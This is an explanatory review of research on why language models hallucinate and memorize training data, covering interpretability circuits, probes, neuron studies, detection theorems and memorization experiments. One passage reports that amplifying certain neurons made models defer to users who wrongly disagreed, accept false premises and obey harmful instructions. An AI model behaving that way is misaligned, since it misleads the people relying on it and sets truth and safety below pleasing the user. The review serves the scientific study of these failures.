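In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the text is formatted as a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Michael Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model apologizes.

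Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it said quite consistently that he plays chess. Suppressing those features during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

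The circuit also makes mistakes. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

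A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. An invented example shows how this affects the bound. Suppose 20% of birthday questions have answers that are missing from the training text. This includes 15% of all questions where the name is also unfamiliar, and 5% where the model recognizes the person. Suppose also that the model gives the right date whenever it has seen it, abstains for unfamiliar names, and spreads its guesses evenly over the year in the remaining cases. It is then wrong about 5% of the time. If the training text never contains "I don't know", the model's δ is 0.15. Error and δ add up to the missing mass of 0.20, as the proof requires.

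A circuit like Claude's is therefore relevant to the size of δ. The Karpathy error is also relevant to the explanation claim. Karpathy's papers probably appear many times in the training text, so the rarity of the fact is a poor explanation for the error. A better explanation is that the model recognized the name, failed to recall a paper, and didn't abstain.

### Errors about facts that were available

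In an earlier study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often errors come from failed recall. They gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "The capital city of France is". They relied on earlier findings that models recall a fact in two steps. MLP layers retrieve many attributes of the subject, and attention in later layers then selects the one that answers the question.

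The researchers used the logit lens to find out which step had failed. This method converts an intermediate activation directly into a ranking of possible next words. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% for the MLP output of at least one layer, they classed the error as a selection failure, and otherwise as a retrieval failure.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
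| Errors from failed retrieval | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

If the correct answer was available inside the network but the model selected another, we shouldn't blame the error on a fact missing from the training text. On these figures, that would rule out the missing-mass explanation for most of Llama-2's errors.

The test is too easy to pass to support such a strong conclusion, though. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a country could easily be among them just because it is loosely connected with the subject. Failed retrieval also doesn't show that the training text lacked the fact. Pythia and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and were about equally accurate, but their shares of retrieval failures were 30% and 67%. At least part of that difference must come from the models or the method,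 not from which facts were in the data.

### Signals in the answer itself

The signals described so far mostly concern the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, looked at what happens after the model has answered. They studied 12 models, including base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, on four sets of factual questions. They trained probes on activations from the answer to predict whether it was wrong, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers but not others. Blocking attention to random words in the question had almost no effect.

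Luo and colleagues call the answers whose prediction changed "question-anchored" and the others "answer-anchored". In a further test, they ran the model on its answer alone, without the question. The probe's predictions for answer-anchored cases barely changed, so the information those predictions relied on had to be in the answer.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct. Answer-anchored answers were more common for obscure subjects, where the model is more likely to lack the fact. Another probe could predict from the activations which group an answer belonged to, with an AUROC of 75% to 93% for the three models in the main results. Using this distinction improved error detection for Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 94.0% on one set of questions and from 70.2% to 79.1% on another.

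The answer-anchored signal comes closest of these findings to a truth signal. It would be evidence against regularity if it could pick out the correct answer to a question whose answer was absent from the training text. But Luo and colleagues compared the groups by accuracy, popularity and how often the model answers "I don't know", and none of these establishes whether a fact was in the training text.

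The probe could also succeed in less surprising ways. The answer may repeat enough of the question for the model to check it against something it has learned. In the paper's example, the answer to "What is the capital of South Carolina?" goes on to mention the South Carolina State House. Some answers are also more common than others. If we know only that someone has asked which country an obscure river is in, "Brazil" is a better guess than "Malta". A probe that used such base rates would break strict regularity, but Kalai and Vempala's weaker version allows moderate differences of this kind. A signal for Ben's birthday would be much harder to reconcile with either version.

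### Do hallucination neurons come from pretraining?

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim a more direct connection between neurons and the proofs. They asked six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. They measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced its answer, then used these measurements to train a classifier to detect wrong answers from as few neurons as possible.

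The classifiers needed at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On new trivia answers they were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, for most models, on questions about invented things, such as who makes a nonexistent medicine. The paper says the chosen neurons beat random ones in every case, but in its own results for Llama-3.1-8B on the invented questions, the chosen neurons scored 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%.

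A classifier can do well on questions about invented things without using a truth signal. Every confident answer to such a question is false, so the classifier can succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name or by distinguishing an answer from a refusal.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Strengthening them generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in when a user wrongly disagreed, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety. The trend had exceptions. In the smallest model, agreement with mistaken users rose at first and then fell.

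To find out where the neurons came from, they ran two tests:

- They applied the classifiers from the instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still detected wrong answers better than chance in all six, with scores above 86% for the Mistral models on trivia.
- They ranked neurons by how much post-training had changed their weights, with 0 for the most changed and 1 for the least. The chosen neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

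These results are good evidence that post-training didn't create the neurons. Gao and colleagues also present the results as empirical support for Kalai and colleagues' theory. That support is weak, because we would expect to find such neurons in base models whatever caused the errors during pretraining. Models that fail to recall facts they have seen many times could have these neurons just as easily as models that lack those facts. Gao and colleagues didn't vary the singleton rate or measure δ, so their tests don't bear on the theorem's premises. In the base models, they measured the neurons' activity but didn't change it, so we don't know whether the neurons cause errors there.

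#### A second look at the neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and could again predict errors from a few neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 81% on trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on questions from web searches.

But Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds a few representatives of a larger group of neurons, much as different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it hadn't selected. It selected no neuron for all three sets, and repeating the search on resampled data gave selections that only partly overlapped.

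Switching off the neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when Cavus and colleagues intervened on random neurons from the same layers. They treat this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, which seems fair, but the effect is small and in the opposite direction from what the name "hallucination neurons" suggests. One possible reason is that their scoring counts a refusal as an error. If switching off the neurons made the model abstain more, its measured accuracy could fall even if it made fewer false statements. The original study also chose its settings partly to preserve accuracy on trivia when the neurons were suppressed, whereas the new one used a fixed setting. Cavus and colleagues did not test where the neurons came from, and they acknowledge that the intervention may have damaged the model's general abilities.

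### The claim that models cannot detect missing grounding

Findings inside networks can refute informal claims about what networks contain, but not a correct theorem. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject OpenAI's view that hallucination is mainly a problem of incentives. They accept that better incentives may make models guess less often, but argue that the transformer design makes hallucination unavoidable. They say a transformer learns which words go together and has no access to the world, so it has "no mechanism for detecting absence of grounding" (grounding is a connection to real facts). They conclude that only an external system can reliably prevent hallucination.

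The claim covers every transformer, so one counterexample would refute it. If "absence of grounding" means that the model lacks information about a subject, Gemma and Claude are counterexamples. Both contain features that respond to unfamiliar names, and changing related features changes whether the model declines to answer. The evidence from Gemma is particularly good because it includes random features as a control and songs released after training.

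Ackermann and Emanuilov can defend their position better by reinterpreting such signals than by denying that they exist. They say that a model's confidence reflects how much similar text it was trained on, not whether a statement is true, and that abstention is another learned pattern, in which certain contexts lead to the words "I don't know". On this view, the features in Gemma and Claude detect when there was little similar training text, and developers have trained the models to produce an apology in those cases.

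Much of this is probably right. A seen-before signal should depend on how much text about a subject the model was trained on, and the low correlations with word probability rule out only the simplest version of the idea. A false story repeated on thousands of websites would still register as seen before, so no such signal would reveal that it was false, though checking the story against reliable records could.

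But this defence doesn't support their conclusion. Ackermann and Emanuilov say that hallucinations arise where the training data are sparse. If so, a signal for sparse data indicates where hallucinations are likely, which is what a model needs to abstain at the right time. The signal serves this purpose even though the model learned from examples how to respond to it. A transformer can abstain even though it must always produce a next word, because it can produce the words "I don't know".

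They also cite their experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report perfect abstention precision. This would show that an external check can work, but not that it is the only thing that can.

A weaker version of their claim, that internal signals are not reliable enough on their own, is still plausible. For example, Claude recognized Karpathy's name and gave a wrong answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, the model leaned towards "yes", even though it contained a feature that distinguished such names from known ones.

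### What a detector can learn from true statements

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) also proves an impossibility theorem, this one about detecting hallucinations. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each a set of the statements true in that world. One of them is the real world, but the detector doesn't know which. It sees the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

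They proved that a detector can always succeed if and only if the real world can be identified from true statements alone, in the same eventual sense. E. Mark Gold studied this kind of identification in 1967, and it is impossible for most lists of worlds.

The proof has two directions. If we can identify the real world, we can check more and more of the model's possible statements against it, and we will eventually find any false one. Conversely, a working detector lets us identify the real world. From a list of possible worlds, we discard every one that lacks a statement we have seen. We run the detector on each remaining world as if it were a language model. The detector will eventually flag any world that contains extra, false statements, so we choose the first world on the list that it does not flag.

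A small example shows why true statements may not be enough. All possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language model can produce any of them. In one possible world every statement is true, so the model never hallucinates. In each of the others, only the statements up to some number n are true.

1. Show the detector statement 1 over and over. If only statement 1 is true, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually say that it does.
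2. When it does, show statement 2 repeatedly. The detector must again say that the model hallucinates, since perhaps only statements 1 and 2 are true.
3. Continue in this way with statements 3, 4, 5 and so on.

Every statement eventually appears, so they are all true and the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector infinitely often classifies the model as hallucinating, and more computing power wouldn't prevent this error.

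Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements of each world are the multiples of some number. They mistakenly say that detection is impossible there, but the smallest number shown so far will eventually identify the real world. The mistake doesn't affect their proof.

Detection becomes possible if the detector also sees false statements labeled as false. Karbasi and colleagues proved this for every countable list of worlds. Whenever a statement labeled "false" arrives, the detector checks whether the model would produce it. If the model would, the detector reports that it hallucinates. Until that happens, it reports that the model doesn't. Every false statement eventually appears, so if the model does hallucinate, the detector will eventually find an example.

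#### Why successful probes don't contradict the theorem

Probes that detect hallucinations are consistent with the impossibility result because they learn from labelled errors. Gao and colleagues gave their classifiers 1,000 wrong answers per model, and Luo and colleagues trained their probes on answers marked right or wrong. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders without labels, but used the models' right and wrong answers to choose a few features from the thousands available. All three studies therefore had the kind of information that makes detection possible in the theorem.

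This agreement only weakly supports the theorem's relevance to real detectors, because the two tasks are different. The theorem is about detecting whether a model ever produces a falsehood, and we already know that current chatbots do. A probe is used to detect which answers are false, and it can be useful even if it is wrong a fifth of the time. The theorem also assumes that the detector has unlimited time and learns only from statements and the model's outputs, whereas a probe uses the model's activations.

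For the same reasons, a useful probe trained without labelled errors wouldn't refute the theorem. To refute it, a detector shown only true statements would eventually have to be right in every possible world on a list where identification is impossible. No experiment on a finite set of questions could show this. But such a probe would make it less plausible that the theorem explains why hallucinations are hard to detect in practice.

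### Internal signals as rewards

Researchers have also used internal signals to train models. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a method in which a probe uses a model's activations to estimate whether a name or other specific item in the model's text is a hallucination. When the probe flags an item, the model has to reconsider it and can retract or correct the claim. Other probes grade the result, and the model receives those grades as rewards.

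Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the labels for these probes, which learn to imitate its judgments at much lower cost. This method therefore depends on labelled errors too. The features come from the model as it was before this training, so the model being trained can change the text that the probes assess, but it can't raise its reward by changing the features themselves.

The difference between retracting and correcting matters for the proofs. To retract a claim at the right time, a model needs only a sign that it lacks the fact, but to correct the claim it needs the right answer. A second attempt could succeed if the model has seen the answer and failed to recall it, as may have happened in many of the errors Yu and colleagues studied. But if the training text never gave Ben's birthday, regularity implies that a second guess after one wrong date has only a 1 in 364 chance of being right. Rewards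 for retraction can also raise δ.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to systems that look up documents before answering. The reward comes from a critic whose input is the size of the attention heads' outputs. The researchers kept the critic fixed during training so that the reward wouldn't change, and they suggest that later versions could update it as the models change. Missing mass matters much less here, because the system can look up facts absent from its training text. The proofs about rare facts don't explain answers that contradict the documents, which are a different kind of error.

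## Whether accurate learning requires memorization

The proofs about hallucination limit what a model can know about facts absent from its training data. Facts that appear exactly once, which the singleton rate counts, raise a different problem, because a model can learn each one only by memorizing it. Image classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training examples, including mislabeled ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. Textbooks, however, usually treat memorizing individual examples as the opposite of learning general patterns.

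Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when the data contain many rare subgroups, a learner must fit the examples that appear only once, including useless ones, to come close to the best possible accuracy.

### Why a learner keeps examples it saw once

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, can be grouped by species, and then within each species into close-ups, birds in foliage and so on. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

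In one of his examples, the training set has 1,000 examples. Half of the source consists of 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half consists of 500,000 freak cases, each with a frequency of one in a million. Every subgroup has one of two labels, chosen by a coin flip, so you can't infer one subgroup's label from another's.

On average, 184 of the uncommon subgroups and 500 of the freak cases will appear exactly once in the training data. The 184 make up 18.4% of future examples, so a learner that guessed their labels would be wrong on half of them and lose 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. Remembering the 500 freak cases gains only 0.025 points. But the learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subgroup it came from, so it has to remember all 684 labels to be sure of getting the useful ones.

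In general, for any learning algorithm:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once in the sample. In the example it is about 0.00027. If α is the frequency of a subgroup chosen at random and n is the number of training examples, then

τ₁ = average of α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ average of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

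The full theorem adds similar terms for examples seen twice, three times and so on. Feldman also works out a more realistic case, a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 training examples and ten labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons. The lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that only guesses the singletons' labels has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

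The result depends on several premises:

- Many subgroups have a frequency of roughly 1/n. If none does, ignoring the singletons costs almost nothing, even if there are many of them.
- The learner doesn't know in advance which subgroups are common, and the labels give no clue.
- Getting one member of a subgroup right makes the model more likely to get the others right. Feldman calls this coupling.
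- If some labels are wrong, the label on a singleton is still more likely to be correct than any alternative.

Coupling is the premise that researchers could most easily examine inside a network, for instance by checking whether members of a subgroup have similar activations. Feldman proves that coupling holds for certain linear classifiers and argues that it probably holds for deep networks too.

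### Leaving one example out

So far the theorem is about fitting examples, which isn't always memorization, since a model may fit an example by applying a general rule. Feldman separates the two by comparing models trained with and without the example:

memorization of an example = P(correct label when the example is in the training set) − P(correct label when it is left out)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose we train 100 networks on a set of photographs that includes an odd picture of a bobsled, and 95 of them label that picture correctly. We train another 100 on the same set without the picture, and only 15 label it correctly. The picture's memorization score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. For an ordinary picture, the figures might be 99 and 97, which gives a score of 0.02.

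The average score over a training set equals the gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a tiny difference due to training on one fewer example. A network with 100% accuracy on its training images and 76% on new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

The same definition can be used to calculate how much accuracy a model loses when memorization is limited. In the coin-flip example, a model is wrong about a left-out label half the time. If a privacy technique caps every memorization score at 0.2, the model must still be wrong about at least 30% of its singletons, which lowers its accuracy by about 5.5 points.

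This loss of accuracy is larger for groups with less data. Feldman considers a ten-label problem with 5,000 subgroups and a cap of 0.5. The cap lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when there are 50,000 training examples and by 3.5 points when there are 10,000. If one data set contains two groups of these sizes, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy.

Not every label is worth memorizing. If a mislabeled picture belongs to a subgroup with many other examples, the model can learn the right label from those, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

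### Storing details that don't matter

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) asked when a model must store nearly everything about an example, including details irrelevant to the task, rather than just its label, which holds little information.

In one of their tasks, each example is a string of bits, and the learner must identify which cluster a new string belongs to. Suppose each string has 1,000 bits. Each cluster has its own set of 100 positions where the bits are always the same, and the other 900 bits are random. With only one string from a cluster, the learner can't determine which 100 bits matter, so it has to store all 1,000, including the 900 irrelevant ones, to classify the next string as accurately as possible. With two strings, it can discard the positions where they differ, which leaves about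 550. With ten strings, about 102 remain.

Brown and colleagues proved that, for tasks like this, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must produce a model containing at least a constant fraction of the n × d bits in its data, where n is the number of examples and d is the length of each. This information is specific to the sample, so even someone who already knew the source perfectly would learn it from the model. For a second task, which imitates next-word prediction, they proved that the model must encode a large subset of its examples almost completely.

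The proofs require many subgroups with exactly one example each, and a learner that knows the kind of problem it faces but not the particular source. They also assume that the subgroups are independent. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images, but believe that weaker results would hold without it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends this theory and also finds memorization necessary when the learner has a single relevant example. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical data sets.

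### Taking the memorized images away

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the explanation on image classifiers. Retraining a network without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images. They then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it.

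About 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were outliers or mislabeled.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images that strongly affected accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on just one training image. In the smaller set CIFAR-100, they removed all the training images in these pairs and retrained:

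| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | All training images | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 test images in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so the removed images had helped the model classify their own counterparts and little else, as Feldman's theory predicts. But some of the effect comes from how people assembled the data. The strongest pairs (influence above 0.4) were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of these showed similar subjects in separate photographs.

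Removing an image also isn't quite the same as preventing a network from memorizing its label, because the network could learn useful visual features from the image without retaining the label.

Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and repeated the procedure by retraining only that layer. Only 38 images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer could classify them without being trained on them. This suggests that most of the memorization takes place in the earlier layers.

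*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey cites its results as further support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorizing rare examples may help a model handle new combinations of them.

### How language models recite text

Most research on memorization inside language models is about verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied it by continuing to train Pythia models from saved checkpoints. They trained two copies on the same data, except that they inserted new passages into one copy's data. The other copy showed what the model would have done without those passages.

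The models had to see a passage many times to memorize it. After seeing a passage once in training with the smaller batch size of 128, the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row. The researchers found other explanations for passages that the original model seemed to have memorized from rare appearances. Over half of these passages were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and others were number sequences or slight variants of more common text.

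Better models memorized more, with later checkpoints reproducing longer stretches than earlier ones. Ordinary passages were also usually easier to memorize than the same words in random order. These results suggest that the models use what they learned about language to reconstruct a passage. Even the copy that was not trained on the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens.

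Huang and colleagues tested the idea by patching activations from the copy that had memorized a passage into the copy that hadn't. Patching a single layer could make the second copy produce the next memorized token or two, but almost never four in a row. They also checked whether a patch still worked when the second copy used its own attention or MLP weights in that layer. In most layers, more than half of the successful patches still worked, so weights from the copy that hadn't memorized the passage could often replace those from the copy that had. In a few early layers, only about 30% did, which suggests that those layers store more of the passage.

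This makes it hard to delete a passage completely. Two existing methods for removing memorized text left 22% of passages fully recoverable from the original prompts. When Huang and colleagues shifted the prompts or replaced some of their words, they could fully recover 56%.

They found that reciting a passage depends on general language ability, whereas in Feldman's result accuracy depends on memorization. Their finding doesn't imply that general ability needs the recited passages.

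### Removing recitation from the weights

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to suppress most recitation without specifying which passages to remove. The method uses loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss bends upward when its weights move in a given direction.

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages, each using its own direction in the weights. Moving along one of these directions ruins one passage, with a curvature of 100, and doesn't affect the other 999, so its average curvature over all the passages is 0.1. A direction that matters a little to every passage, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Directions that serve a single passage are therefore flatter on average than shared ones, and removing the flattest directions should remove recitation first.

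Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and removed low-curvature directions from the MLP weights of three late layers. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on memorized training passages that were not used to tune the method. On famous historical quotations, it fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% under an earlier method that had to learn from examples of memorized text.

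Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized sums or calculates with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

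The edit raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 20%. Shifted prompts also doubled the length of text the edited model could still recite, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The result therefore conflicts less than it first seems to with the view of Huang and colleagues, who expected memorization to be very difficult to isolate without harming the model. Together, the two studies suggest that recitation and general ability overlap in the weights, but not so completely that removing one destroys the other.

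The same edit improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images, and it memorized most of those labels. The edit reduced the share of these images that received their random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and 66.5% then received their true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is consistent with Feldman, because the training set presumably contained many similar, correctly labeled images for most of the mislabeled ones.

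### Giving memorization its own neurons

Editing a finished model is difficult partly because training doesn't keep memorized text in a separate part of the model. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, showed this with small models trained on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 sequences repeated 128 times each. Deleting the neurons responsible for the repeated sequences did little damage to the model when those sequences included strings of random tokens. It did more damage when they were ordinary stories, apparently because the model had stored them using the same features it needed for stories in general.

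Reserving some neurons for repeated text during training did not solve the problem. The other neurons learned less because they were never trained on the repeated stories, and they came to depend on the reserved ones.

The method that worked, MemSinks, gives every sequence an identifier that switches on a fixed subset of "sink" neurons. All sequences share the remaining neurons. Details specific to one story build up in its sinks, where other stories rarely overwrite them, while the shared neurons learn what the stories have in common. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

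They tried this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text with a small number of repeated stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as models trained normally, and at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

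So a model can benefit from repeated text without retaining all of it word for word. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly at small scale and that their method needs labels showing which sequences are copies of each other. The method tolerated errors in up to 10% of these labels.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured total memorization in bits. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The higher the probability a model assigns to a sequence, the fewer bits a compression program needs to encode it using the model, and this reduction is the amount memorized. As the researchers added data, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing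 each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on another family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for small sets of weights added to an existing model, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for factual knowledge.

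The highest of these figures matters for the two theorems because it implies that memorizing labels takes few parameters. Storing one of ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so at that figure the labels of all 8,500 singletons in Feldman's Zipf example would fit in about 8,000 parameters, not counting whatever the network needs to recognize each example again.

A language model can be too small to store more than a tiny fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of the text. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only 0.5% of it. Brown and colleagues proved that, under certain premises, a near-optimal learner must store a constant fraction of its data. Unless that fraction is extremely small for web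 text, either the model is well short of optimal or the premises don't describe its training. If the premises fail, the most likely reason is redundancy, because a model trained on many documents that share a pattern can discard the details specific to each.

Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on real text began to replace memorized details with general patterns once the data exceeded the models' capacity.

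### Recited passages and memorized labels

Researchers use "memorization" both for reciting a training example verbatim and for a high leave-one-out score, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a model has seen a story 128 times and can recite it. If we remove one copy and retrain, the model still sees the other 127 and still recites the story, so every copy has a leave-one-out score close to zero. The odd bobsled picture, by contrast, had a score of 0.80, but the network that labels it correctly has no way to reproduce it.

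The two kinds of memorization also tend to involve different data. A language model can usually recite a passage only if it was repeated in the training data, whereas Feldman's theorem is mainly about examples that appear once. Huang and colleagues also make this point, noting that the texts language models memorize are "neither long-tail nor noisy".

Merullo and colleagues deleted nearly all recitation while leaving logical reasoning intact, but this doesn't refute Feldman's theorem, which doesn't predict that reasoning will suffer. The theorem predicts errors on rare cases whose labels a model can't work out from the rest of its data. A logic puzzle whose rules are all in the prompt is not such a case, and neither is a question that comes with a source text.

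Answering factual questions from memory is much closer to what the theorem is about, and accuracy on these questions did fall. Merullo and colleagues compared 26 kinds of fact. For the least frequent, such as the chief executives of companies, accuracy fell by as much as 78% relative to the original model. For the most frequent, such as the largest cities of countries, it changed by only a few points. This is weak evidence for Feldman's prediction, because the ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from a related model trained on different data, and because companies differ from countries in ways other than frequency. For instance, a model might guess a country's largest city by naming its most famous one.

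Several studies from 2026 report that overall performance hardly depends on memorization. In *Memory Dial* (2026), researchers trained models that differed only in how strongly training encouraged memorization, and performance on new examples stayed stable. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the 10% of training sequences that a classifier considered most likely to be memorized. Perplexity on new code rose from 6.13 to 6.14, and results on five general benchmarks barely changed.

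That looks very different from the losses in Feldman and Zhang's removal experiments. However, the content of a passage that a model is likely to recite may also appear elsewhere in the data, so removing the passage would do little harm. The model had also been pretrained before the experiment and had already learned a great deal. An average over all new examples can also change very little when accuracy drops sharply on a few rare ones. If accuracy falls by 30 points on 1% of the questions, the average falls by only 0.3 points.

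Other recent work is closer to Feldman's conditions. In *TRAP* (2026), language models memorized associations more strongly when there was no rule they could learn instead, even at the point in training where they did best on new data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues separated the memorization of repeated sequences from that of rare ones. They found that the lower layers were the most involved, and that changing a small set of parameters could remove memorization. The effect of such a change on rare facts would be especially informative.

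*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test. The researchers trained an image classifier with and without a penalty that stops memorization, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes that had fewer than 80 training images. Results for larger classes were mixed, and some improved.

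Feldman's theory leads us to expect this pattern. But the penalty acted throughout training, so it may have made anything harder to learn from a few images, including general features. Also, a class with 79 images is not a singleton, although it may contain subgroups that appear only once.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

A better test would remove the memorized component from a finished model, then compare rare subgroups with common ones that are otherwise alike. The easiest way to get such subgroups is to invent them. For example, researchers could make up 50,000 companies, assign each to one of ten industries at random, and write many differently worded texts about each company, all mentioning its industry.

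1. Decide at random how many texts about each company go into the training data, using a long-tailed distribution. Some companies will appear once and others fifty times or more, but frequency will be the only systematic difference between them.
2. Train a model and ask for each company's industry in new wording. Compare only rare and common companies that the model gets right with similar confidence, since otherwise any damage would affect the less certain answers first.
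3. Remove the memorized component, by editing low-curvature directions or by switching off sink neurons. In a separate copy, make random changes to the weights that raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, removal included, with some companies' texts left out. This gives leave-one-out scores for the edited model and shows whether the edit reduced label memorization or only recitation.
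5. Compare the loss of accuracy on rare and common companies, in both the edited copy and the randomly damaged one.

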